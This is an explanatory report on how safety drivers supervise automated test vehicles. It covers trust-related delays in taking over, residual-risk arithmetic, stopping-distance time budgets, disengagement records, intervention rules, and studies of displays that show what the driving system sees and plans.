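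Drivers with high trust and drivers with low trust noticed something at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers waited longer to steer. Both groups first showed surprise seven to eight seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the wait in terms of looming, the growth of an object's image in the eye as it gets closer. When drivers expect to stop the car themselves, they act once the object looms more than it should. If they expect the car to brake, some looming is normal, so more has to build up before they realise that anything is wrong. The explanation also fits a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), in which adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond when the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers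 using ordinary cruise control, which does not slow down for other cars.

Expectation alone can't explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These 25 seem to have shown surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference did not pass a strict significance test. Perhaps the drivers who crashed noticed the object late and then waited too long to respond. The experiment also can't separate expectation from fatigue, because every participant met the object only after 30 minutes.

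Another weakness is that participants rated their trust after they had either crashed into the object or avoided it. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag without touching the wheel may well explain this by saying that they trusted the car. This could affect the division into high and low trust, which relies on participants' memory, but not the timings.

The crash rate could be too high or too low. Some drivers may have felt less urgency than they would in traffic, because the object was a bag or an inflatable car and a test leader sat in the back. But of the 55 drivers who avoided the object, most steered across an otherwise empty track and only six braked. On a busy road, some of them might have had no room to steer around it.

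#### Later evidence

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* had no group that drove by hand, but the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* included manual driving for comparison. Its participants made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when the car was driving than when they were, and were closer to a collision by then. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard. The only significant difference in first looks came from a pedestrian event that never turned into a conflict, and the paper treats it as a possible false positive. Drivers in Gothenburg also looked in time but acted late.

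Expectations unrelated to automation also affect braking. *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) found that people in a virtual driving task braked more slowly when their expectations about distractors were not met, although they kept to their lane more precisely. This result only indirectly supports the explanation of the track crashes, because it concerns distractors rather than trust in a car.

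### Whether trained drivers do better

None of these experiments tested drivers who supervise automated vehicles. Professionals differ from the participants in some ways that should help them and in others that could make them more likely to miss failures.

Trained test drivers may do better than the drivers who crashed on the track. None of the 26 low-trust drivers in Gothenburg crashed, and test drivers should behave like them if selection and training produce drivers who expect failures, as AVSC wants. Most of the supervising drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed preferred to take control in a risky situation, whereas the drivers who crashed on the track waited for the car to act.

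Supervising drivers also see more failures than most study participants do. A participant who has watched a car drive perfectly for half an hour has seen none of its errors, while the driver of an early prototype may have to correct it many times in a shift and so has little reason to expect perfection. Professionals can also learn what tends to go wrong. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 participants to identify predictable failures. When one of these was coming, they changed how they monitored, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. But all 16 had the training, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training and how much from the visible clues that made those failures predictable.

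The opposing argument is that expertise has not prevented lapses in vigilance in other professions. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants and patient monitoring among the jobs that depend on vigilance, and points out that the old vigilance problems return when automated equipment malfunctions.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides more direct evidence from medicine. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 showing none into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, but these were experts doing the job they had trained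 for, and they missed more when cancer was rare, much as Wolfe's volunteers had with rare targets.

Professional test drivers also work in harder conditions than the participants in the experiments. Their shifts last hours instead of 30 or 40 minutes, and a good system may go for weeks without a dangerous error. After half an hour, the participants in Gothenburg had come to expect the car to brake. Vasquez had completed her route 73 times in automated mode.

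Some employers, including Uber, have told their drivers to wait before taking over, which introduces the same delay that caused the crashes on the track. Drivers who follow this instruction have to watch a hazard get closer while they give the car a chance to respond, no matter how little they trust it.

Training and experience probably help most by correcting the driver's expectation that the car will cope, at least for weaknesses the driver knows about and when the company allows an early takeover. They are much less likely to remove the effects of watching for a long time or of failures being rare, and the results from radiologists are evidence that they don't. The 28% figure can't serve as an estimate of how often professionals miss failures, because it comes from one staged event and from people who had supervised this kind of car for only half an hour. But a developer who assumes a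 much lower rate for its own drivers should measure it.

Classroom knowledge alone is a poor basis for that assumption. The participants in Gothenburg had heard that the car might not respond to objects in its lane, and more than a quarter of them still hit one.

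## Working out how often and how fast the driver must act

Interface designers should first estimate how much risk remains with the driver on board and how much time the driver has to respond to each kind of failure that he or she must catch. Without these estimates, designers can't tell whether a new alert would remove much of that risk or come early enough to help.

Residual risk is the car's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of failures the driver doesn't handle. If a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to handle one in 50, an error goes unhandled every 50,000 miles on average.

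A developer should calculate this separately for each type of failure, because the type that causes the most interventions may not pose the most risk. Suppose a car has two faults. It brakes too late behind a turning vehicle once every 500 miles, and the driver, who has seen this many times, fails to handle one case in 200. It overlooks an object lying in the road once every 20,000 miles, and the driver fails to handle four cases in ten. The driver therefore fails to handle late braking once every 100,000 miles and an overlooked object once every 50,000. The car brakes late 40 times for every object it overlooks, but overlooked objects account for two-thirds of the cases the driver fails to handle.

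### Why a better system can make testing more dangerous

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk built a model of road testing around this multiplication. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), they wanted developers to publish a safety case, a structured argument that a test programme is safe. A credible safety case has to show that the driver is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately. It also has to show that a person can effectively supervise a system that fails in the same way and as often as the one being tested.

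It may seem odd to ask whether the failures suit the driver, since fewer failures ought to be better. But Koopman and Osyk argue that drivers become less reliable as failures become rarer, and they distinguish five regions:

1. The system fails dangerously every few seconds. The driver should end the test, and the car shouldn't be on a public road at all.
2. It fails fairly often but works most of the time. The driver stays attentive because the next failure may be only minutes away. The main risks are a badly chosen or badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue.
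3. It fails infrequently. The driver may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to be a serious danger. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision".
4. It fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. If it warns early enough, even a fairly disengaged driver can cope.
5. It practically never fails. The driver is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong.

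Hypothetical curves illustrate the model. In the more pessimistic one, the test car and its driver together are less safe for a while than a person driving an ordinary car.

The numbers in the table below are also hypothetical and only show how the multiplication works. The last column is based on an assumed 100 miles per driver per shift.

| Version of the system (hypothetical) | Miles between failures | Miss rate | Miles between unhandled failures | Shifts between failures for one driver |
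|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 5% | 40,000 | 20 |
| Middle, with half the miss rate | 2,000 | 2.5% | 80,000 | 20 |
| Late | 50,000 | 25% | 200,000 | 500 |

Between the early and middle versions, failures become 20 times rarer, but the driver becomes 50 times as likely to miss one, so unhandled failures become two and a half times as frequent. The late version is the safest, although its driver misses a quarter of the failures. Even without a driver, it would fail only once every 50,000 miles, which is less often than failures go unhandled in the middle version with a driver.

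Halving the driver's miss rate with the middle version does as much good as halving that version's failure rate, and a better interface might achieve this without any change to the driving software. The middle version would still be slightly worse than the early one. To match the early version, the driver would have to miss no more than 2% of the middle version's failures.

Koopman and Osyk recommend that supervision become stricter as a system goes from immature to moderately mature, and that developers revisit the safety case as the failure rate falls. A company that sees its system improving may instead be tempted to relax supervision, for instance by taking the second person out of the car, as Uber did a few months before the Tempe crash.

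The failure rate doesn't always fall. TechSpot reported in 2026 that, according to former Tesla employees, drivers could need to intervene more or less often after each software update. After a bad update, a driver used to a late version may be supervising a car that fails as often as an early one. Using the table's numbers, the car would fail every 100 miles and the driver would miss 25% of failures, so one failure would get past the driver every 400 miles until the driver adjusted or the company withdrew the update.

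### How much of this curve rests on evidence

Laboratory experiments support the claim that people monitor reliable systems less well. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants did a flight task by hand while watching simulated aircraft displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more participants trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse as they gained experience with the system. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to report the same two studies, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

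None of this shows that residual risk rises as failures become rarer. It rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks, and the picture-search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner shows that this needn't happen. People missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but the number of missed tools per 1,000 pictures fell from 35 to 3 because there were so few to miss.

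A driver's miss rate also can't exceed 100%, so a driver who misses 7% of failures when they are common can become at most about 14 times worse, while the failures may become hundreds of times rarer. A deep valley is possible only if drivers are nearly perfect at first and then deteriorate quickly. The 0.1% in the table is based on that assumption.

Some evidence weighs against near-perfect supervision early in testing, though it is plausible because someone who corrects a car several times a day expects trouble. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire, cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Later papers that repeat Koopman and Osyk's model don't settle whether early supervision is near-perfect. For example, *Classification of Safety Driver Attention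 During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), which introduces a monitoring system for supervising drivers, takes the relationship between failure rate and human performance from Koopman and Osyk.

Developers should therefore expect the miss rate to rise as their system improves. Each company has to find out whether its own drivers' miss rate rises fast enough to make testing more dangerous.

### Dividing up the time budget

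The time budget has to cover the time the driver takes to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and move a foot or a hand, plus the time the car then takes to slow down or turn.

Drivers can take a long time to notice a silent failure, and even longer to decide what to do. On the Gothenburg test track, even drivers with low trust in the car took several seconds to steer after they were first surprised. Reliable automation probably slows both noticing and deciding. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on driver assistance, points out that people respond more slowly when they are not mentally prepared to intervene. The physical movement takes less time if the driver's foot is already over the brake.

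The car's own part is a matter of physics. If *v* is the speed, *t* the driver's response time (noticing, deciding and moving together) and *a* the rate of braking, the distance needed to stop is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, a car braking hard at 7 m/s² stops in about 23 metres. A driver who responds in one second needs about 41 metres in all, and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs about 68.

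| Speed | Braking alone | With a 1-second response | With a 2.5-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 9 m | 20 m | 37 m |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 23 m | 41 m | 68 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 60 m | 89 m | 133 m |

Suppose an obstacle comes into view 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. A driver who responds in one second stops nine metres short of it, but one who takes 2.5 seconds has only five metres left for braking and hits it at about 35 mph. These figures assume a dry road and brakes that reach full force at once, so real stopping distances will be longer.

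A designer can also start from the distance and work out how long the driver has to react. Braking takes 23 of those 50 metres, and the car covers the other 27 in a second and a half. The driver has to notice, decide and move within that time. A warning message that takes a second to read would use up two-thirds of it.

Recordings from real traffic show that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before.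 When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement.

Taking over didn't necessarily make things worse, since drivers tend to take over while a gap is shrinking, and their braking needs time to work. But a designer who treats the disengagement as the end of the response will overestimate the margin. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the system was still engaged, so the disengagement doesn't reliably mark the start of the response either.

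### Reaction times in California's test records

California requires companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements and collisions, and some reports include the driver's reaction time. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed reports covering September 2014 to November 2016. In that period, 144 vehicles drove about 1.1 million automated miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 collisions. The average reaction time was 0.85 seconds, close to the 0.82 seconds an earlier study found for braking in ordinary test cars.

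A response time of 0.85 seconds is too short for the stopping-distance formula. California defined reaction time as the time from an alert about a technical failure to the driver taking manual control. This leaves out the time it takes to detect the failure, which may be the longest part of the response when the failure is silent.

The average also doesn't show how slow the slowest responses are. Banerjee and colleagues found a long tail of slow responses, including one of nearly four hours at Volkswagen, which they suspected was an error. If a driver responds in 0.8 seconds in 19 cases out of 20 and in five seconds in the other one, the average is about one second. But if only 2.5 seconds are available for the response, this driver misses 5% of failures. The miss rate depends on how many responses take longer than the time available, so a designer needs to know how long the slowest few per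 cent take.

Other studies give higher average times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. One of them, by Favarò and colleagues (2019), covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of 2.72 seconds across a set of studies that includes many simulator experiments. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. Another likely reason is that test drivers are supposed to be watching the road when the alert comes, while many experiments give participants something else to do.

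Traffic also affects response time. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond to an urgent takeover request in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A time budget based on tests on an empty track would be too short for a city street.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that reaction times grew as companies accumulated miles, and concluded that drivers become less alert as the system improves. This trend fits Koopman and Osyk's model, but the correlations were only 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for less than 4% of the variation in either company's reaction times. The drivers, the routes and the kinds of failure may also have changed over those two years.

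#### Failures that nobody noticed

A disengagement happens only if the driver or the system notices something. If a car passes too close to a cyclist while the supervising driver is looking in the mirror, and the cyclist swerves out of the way, there is no disengagement to report.

If a driver catches 90 of a car's 100 dangerous errors, and the other ten do no harm because other people get out of the way, the company's records will contain only 90 successful disengagements. The miss rate will appear to be zero when it is really 10%. Recorded reaction times are biased in the same way, because they leave out errors the driver never reacted to. Companies can also differ over which disengagements they have to report, and Banerjee and colleagues could not estimate how many were missing from the reports.

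Most disengagements don't prevent a crash. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained drivers around Phoenix in 2019. For each disengagement, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had left the system on. Only 29 simulations, less than 0.1%, ended in contact. This implies at least 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles, but only one avoided contact every 210,000 miles.

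Even these data don't give a miss rate. Waymo counted 18 actual contacts, one of them in a car with nobody at the wheel. The other 17 can't all be counted as misses, because in 14 of the 18 another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, and a supervising driver can do little about that. The method also starts from disengagements and contacts, so it leaves out near misses that no one noticed.

### When the driver should take over

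Instructions to hold back from intervening, like those at Uber and one of the Chinese companies, leave drivers less time to act but let engineers see more of the car's mistakes.

Tesla has employed people to look for such mistakes. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* relays an October 2024 Business Insider report about Project Rodeo, a specialised team that Tesla trained to push the limits of its software. Drivers who seek out trouble should find faults sooner than those who avoid it. But on public roads they also expose other people to risk without their consent, and The Drive complained that such testing turns everyone else into guinea pigs.

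Whether a driver can safely wait to see if the car will brake depends on how early it normally does. At 40 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², starts to slow 80 metres before an obstacle. If it doesn't, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond can still stop with 12 metres to spare. A car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² doesn't start to slow until 46 metres before the obstacle. A driver who waits that long and then takes 2.5 seconds to respond will hit the obstacle at almost full speed, so the driver of this car has to take over before knowing whether it would have stopped.

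#### A takeover that caused a crash

Early takeovers carry risks too. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the second lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A car on its left began moving into the minivan's lane to get round a truck. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The two collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

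The driver had not seen the motorcycle. Waymo wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that its system had been tracking both vehicles and, according to a simulation, would have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a crash. Waymo had an obvious interest in that result, and two years later its own researchers described such simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

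Even if the simulation was right, the crash is a poor argument for waiting. The driver's mistake was to steer into a lane without knowing it was clear. Braking in the same lane would probably have been safer, since the motorcyclist had already moved out from behind the minivan. But braking can also cause a collision. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a Waymo prototype was yielding to a pedestrian but hadn't stopped. The driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the prototype ran into the back of it.

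Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate leaves out crashes caused by unnecessary takeovers, so a developer has to add them. If drivers take over unnecessarily once every 200 miles and one such takeover in 1,000 causes a crash, these takeovers cause one crash every 200,000 miles. The late version in the hypothetical table has unhandled failures at the same rate. As a system improves, unnecessary takeovers can come to cause a large part of the total harm.

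#### Rules for intervening

A company could give its drivers rules like these:

- Take over at once if someone is in the car's path or moving towards it and the car isn't responding. Do the same if it is unclear what the car is about to do.
- For other hazards, take over no later than a set point, even if the car might still cope. The company should work out this point for each speed and manoeuvre, using a slow response time such as 2.5 seconds. Drivers need to practise recognising it on a closed track, because few people can judge 68 metres by eye.
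- Brake in the lane unless a vehicle is too close behind or braking can't prevent the crash. Change lanes only if the other lane is clear, which means checking the mirrors throughout the drive and not just in an emergency.
- Report takeovers that turn out to have been unnecessary. The company must not count them against the driver.

When a driver takes over early, engineers don't see what the car would have done, but simulation can recover much of that information. Waymo's method starts with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings just before the disengagement and runs the same version of the driving software for a few more seconds. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user, a second model estimates how that person would have braked or swerved. Engineers can then see whether the car would have hit anyone. The result depends on the model of human behaviour, and in the published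 results Waymo gave each person only one possible reaction, although real people vary. Even so, simulating the outcome is usually better than putting a pedestrian at risk to observe it.

Waiting is still reasonable when a mistake would only cause a delay, for example when the car hesitates behind a parked van with no traffic around. If engineers need to observe a dangerous failure in full, they can stage it on a closed track with a dummy in the road.

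## Showing the driver what the system sees and plans

By the time a driver can see that the car isn't braking for an obstacle, it may be too late to stop. But the driving software plans its braking before it applies the brakes. If a display showed that plan, the driver could find out sooner that the car isn't going to stop.

Such a display helps the driver notice a silent failure by comparing the road with what the system shows. If a piece of timber lies in the lane and the display marks the vans on either side but not the timber, the system has probably missed it. If the planned path on the display runs through the timber, the car is about to hit it. *Walking the Line*, a project led by the psychologist Kyung Hun Jung at Kennesaw State University, set out to test this idea. The displayed route might reveal a coming crash even if the car never requests a takeover, whereas research on takeovers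 has assumed that a car at its limits will request one in time.

The driver still has to make the comparison, because on its own the display looks normal.

### What each display reveals and hides

| Display | What it can reveal | What it hides | What it costs the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object markers (boxes around whatever the system has detected) | An object with no marker, or with the wrong label | Whether the car will respond to an object it has marked | Noticing that something is missing; boxes can also cover what they mark |
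| Planned path (a line showing where the car will go next) | A path that runs through an object or out of the lane, whatever the cause | A conflict with someone who has not yet moved into the path | Checking the line against the road; it may also influence which way the driver steers |
| Confidence level (a number or colour showing how sure the system is) | Doubt about an object or the road ahead | Objects the system missed altogether, and confident mistakes | Reading the level and deciding what it calls for |
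| Markers and path together | Whether the system missed the object in its path or detected it and planned badly | Wrong predictions about how other people will move | The most to look at |

Showing the planned path lets the driver catch the widest range of errors, because a missed object, a wrong prediction and a bad decision can all produce a path that runs through an obstacle. For his dissertation, Spiessl built a path display to help drivers notice slow drift out of the lane, which is hard to detect, because the displayed path departs from the course of the road before the car does.

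The line showing the car's planned path has to reach far enough ahead for the driver to stop before hitting an obstacle. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond needs 68 metres to stop. The car travels that far in 3.8 seconds at constant speed, so a line covering only the next three seconds would reach an obstacle too late for the driver to stop. A line covering five seconds is long enough at speeds up to 65 mph.

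The display also has to show whether the car plans to brake. Suppose a car is doing 40 mph with an obstacle 89 metres ahead, and the display draws a line along the path it plans to cover in the next five seconds. The line will be 89 metres long if the car has no plan to brake, and 78 metres long if it plans to stop just in time. Few drivers could tell those two lines apart from behind the wheel. A separate mark at the point where the car plans to stop would make the difference obvious, and a driver who saw no mark at 89 metres would still have about a second to spare.

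This works only if the system normally detects obstacles at that distance. If it usually detects them at 60 metres, the stopping mark will usually be missing at 89 metres, and drivers will learn to ignore its absence.

A displayed path might also affect what the driver does after taking over. *GPS Effect on a Take-Over Response from a Level-2 Automated Vehicle*, another project from Jung's group, puts forward the hypothesis that drivers who take over at a T-junction to avoid a crash will steer in the direction of the displayed route. If this is right, a path that leads towards the hazard could lead the driver to steer towards it.

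### Forty-eight drivers and six silent failures each

Wang, He and colleagues (2026, *From Awareness to Intent*) compared having no display with showing markers, a planned path or both. Their 48 participants were ordinary drivers aged 23 to 42 who owned a car with driver assistance or said they knew how it worked. They sat in a moving simulator that drew the displays over the view of the road, as a windscreen projection would. The study took place in Guangzhou, China.

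Each group of 12 drivers used a different kind of display, and half of each group drove by day and half at night. The markers were coloured boxes with text labels. The path was a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area showing the car's margin for braking and steering. Wang and colleagues left out confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers.

After practising with one silent failure, each driver met six more on a loop through a simulated city. Three involved hazards in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three involved hazards hidden at first by trees and fences at a junction, an advertising board or a parked vehicle. Either the hazard or whatever hid it was visible for at least eight seconds. In each failure, drivers got no alarm, and the display left out the hazard's marker, drew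 the path through the hazard, or did both, depending on the group.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the events. The paper reports 218 events (186 takeovers and 32 misses), but 48 drivers with six failures each should have produced 288, and it doesn't explain the difference. Drivers also learned to expect failures from the practice run and from how often failures occurred, so the 15% miss rate doesn't show how often a supervising driver would miss a rare failure.

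The type of display had no significant main effect on whether drivers took over, but it did affect how they rated their situation awareness and trust in the system when asked after each event. The table compares each display with no display. The last two columns come from a statistical model that splits a display's effect on takeovers into an indirect effect through awareness and a direct effect.

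| Display | Reported situation awareness (average 5.2) | Trust (average 46) | Effect on taking over through awareness | Direct effect on taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.61 higher | No significant difference | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Markers and path | No significant difference | 20.8 higher | 0.21 | −0.02 |

#### The indirect effect

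A display's indirect effect on takeover, the part that works through awareness, is estimated by multiplying two effects. The marker display raised awareness by 0.84 on the model's scale, and each point of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.51, which gives an indirect effect of 0.43. The indirect effect was statistically significant for all three displays, and none of the direct effects was. Wang and colleagues conclude that displays help drivers take over mainly by making them more aware of the situation.

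The path display's indirect effect of 0.33 and direct effect of −0.34 nearly cancel out, so drivers who saw the path were about as likely to take over as drivers who saw nothing. The direct effect is too uncertain to show that the path did any harm. But a developer needs drivers to take over, so greater awareness is of little use if it doesn't lead to more takeovers.

The link between awareness and taking over is also weaker evidence than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted. Someone who has just failed to notice a pedestrian will probably give a low rating. That alone would make awareness ratings correlate with takeovers, even if awareness had no influence on takeovers. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. They assigned the displays at random but couldn't assign awareness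 that way.

The lack of a main effect also does not show that the displays were useless. With 12 drivers per display, the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a display that made a worthwhile difference.

#### What counted as a success

A takeover counted as successful if the driver pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel or turned the wheel more than 10 degrees during the event. The simulator then paused, so it is unknown whether the car would have missed the hazard. On average, drivers had 1.1 seconds left before the collision. At 50 km/h a car covers about 15 metres in that time, barely more than it needs to stop under hard braking, so some of these takeovers may have come too late to avoid a collision.

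Lighting and visibility mattered far more than the display. At night, drivers were less likely to take over, and their margin was 0.6 seconds shorter. The margin was also about a second shorter for hazards that were hidden at first than for visible ones. A missing marker can't alert the driver to a pedestrian behind an advertising board, because neither the system nor the driver can see her yet. According to the paper's discussion, drivers were more aware at night, but its results show they were less aware.

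The displays were also more dependable than real ones would be. They matched the simulated road except during failures, so any mismatch meant danger. A real system may leave a litter bin or a distant pedestrian unmarked without consequence, and a driver who sees this all day will take less notice of a missing box. The study doesn't report whether the displays caused unnecessary takeovers, which can also cause crashes.

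### Earlier tests of paths and highlights

Earlier simulator studies found more benefit in showing drivers the planned path. According to Wang and colleagues, *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) showed that the projected path improved drivers' responses to silent failures. Wang and colleagues also cite Ono and colleagues (2019), who reported that drivers intervened better with trajectory pointers, which mark where the car will be a set time ahead.

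These results needn't conflict with the Guangzhou study, which found no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues describe the hazards in earlier work on silent failures as relatively simple, and a planned path that runs straight into a visible obstacle is easier to judge than one that passes a parked van with a pedestrian behind it. Their study could also have missed a real benefit. Displaying the planned path is therefore still worth trying in a test vehicle, especially for obstacles already in the lane.

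The evidence for markers is more mixed. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator study of 20 drivers from the San Francisco Bay Area. They supervised a car that stopped at junctions to let others pass, while boxes highlighted some of the road users. The researchers then froze the scene, removed the pedestrians and vehicles, and asked where they had been. Participants correctly located 60% of the highlighted road users and 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

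The average combines effects in opposite directions. In light traffic, highlighting made drivers much more likely to know about a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, but in dense traffic it made them less accurate about cars in the centre of their view. Gao and colleagues suggest that those cars were already easy to see and the boxes only added to the drivers' workload. They compared many combinations of road user and traffic, so the weaker results may be due to chance, but the pedestrian result was strong.

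The Guangzhou results are also evidence against showing more, because drivers who saw only markers reported higher awareness than drivers who saw markers and a path. On a busy street, marking only the few road users who could come into the test vehicle's path would be better than putting a box round everyone. However, all the boxes in the junction study marked things the system had detected, so the study doesn't show whether drivers would notice a missing box, as they'd have to in a silent failure.

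#### Light at the edge of the windscreen

The position of a display can matter as much as its content. In *Supporting the changing driver's task*, Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016) compared three interfaces with 37 people aged 20 to 64, who supervised a simulated car in slow motorway traffic with a tablet beside them for news and music. One interface used only sounds, another added an icon behind the steering wheel, and the third added coloured light around the wheel and along the edges of the windscreen and side windows. The lights came on at the side where the driver needed to look.

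When two motorways merged, the icon and the light warned of approaching traffic without sound. Participants noticed the light in 19 of 23 cases (83%) and the icon in 9 of 22 (41%). A driver can notice a glow at the edge of the windscreen while looking at the road or a tablet, but has to look at an icon to see it.

Noticing more didn't lead to fewer crashes. In emergencies, participants crashed in 10 of 49 cases with the light interface, which also vibrated the seat, compared with 6 of 47 with the icon and 7 of 48 with sounds alone. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the light helped. Seventeen participants said that the light interface attracted attention but was too much, and the researchers suspect that it startled some of them.

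A light that points at a hazard works only if the system has detected the hazard, so it can't expose a silent failure. Van den Beukel and colleagues also point out that people find it harder to draw a conclusion from something missing than from something added. In one scenario, the car ahead left the lane and the system, which had no car left to follow, asked the driver to take over. Participants did so successfully in only half of the cases. A driver who has to notice a missing hazard marker must make the same kind of inference, but without a request to prompt it. A display that draws the planned path through an obstacle gives the driver a visible sign of the failure.

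### Asking the person only about doubtful cases

Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, want to relieve the operator of looking for objects that the system has missed, rather than help with this task, because people do it badly.

Kuribayashi and colleagues propose making the system cautious and letting the operator dismiss its false alarms. A car that treats every doubtful pedestrian as about to cross will rarely endanger one, but it will often brake unnecessarily. A less cautious car drives more smoothly but misses more pedestrians who do cross. When the proposed system can't tell whether someone standing by a parked car is going to cross, it asks the operator. If the operator says no, the car keeps its speed. If the operator doesn't answer, the car slows down. If the operator wrongly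 says no and the person steps out, a separate short-range system should detect this and brake hard, so in principle the mistake makes the ride less comfortable but not less safe.

They tried this in a simulator with 18 people who held driving licences and played Tetris on a phone while the car drove at up to 50 km/h. An alarm announced each doubtful pedestrian six seconds before the car would start to brake. Participants could overrule the car in four ways:

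| Method | Correct outcomes | Times the car failed to stop for a crossing pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the accelerator, no display | 89% | 4 of 54 |
| Pressing the accelerator, with a display of what the system recognised | 87% | 6 of 54 |
| Pressing a button on the steering wheel, with the display | 79% | 8 of 53 |
| Touching the pedestrian on the display | 91% | 4 of 53 |

Touching the pedestrian also kept the car's speed steadiest. Participants found both the touchscreen and the button less demanding than the accelerator. They liked the button best, although it produced the most errors of the four interfaces, so preference alone would have been a poor guide to choosing one. Kuribayashi and colleagues didn't test the differences in accuracy for statistical significance, but the gap between the button and the touchscreen is large enough to take seriously. They think the touchscreen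 worked better because the information and the control were in the same place.

The last column shows how much the proposal depends on emergency braking, which the researchers did not include in the experiment. Even with the best method, the car failed to stop for about one crossing pedestrian in 13, and emergency braking would have to catch all of these cases. That might be reasonable in a finished vehicle, but in a test vehicle the developer is still testing the emergency braking too, so the operator's answers would be critical to safety after all.

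The method also doesn't help with pedestrians the system never detects, because it displays no questions about them. Someone in a test vehicle still has to watch for those pedestrians, and that person can't also be playing Tetris. A co-driver could answer the questions while the supervising driver watches the road, provided the driver can still brake at any time.

### Whether displays distract drivers or breed trust

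The usual objection to a detailed display is that people will look at it instead of the road, as drivers did with the status tablet in Cai and colleagues' study. In the two accelerator conditions of the pedestrian experiment, participants did two percentage points worse when they could also see what the system had recognised. Kuribayashi and colleagues attribute this to divided attention, but the difference is too small to support that explanation by itself.

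Van den Beukel and colleagues cite an on-road study by Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland (2011) in which displaying the system's state improved drivers' situation awareness. They also cite warnings that continuously displaying everything the system can do would clutter the view and confuse drivers. Both can be true, since a small display may inform drivers without distracting them as a large one would.

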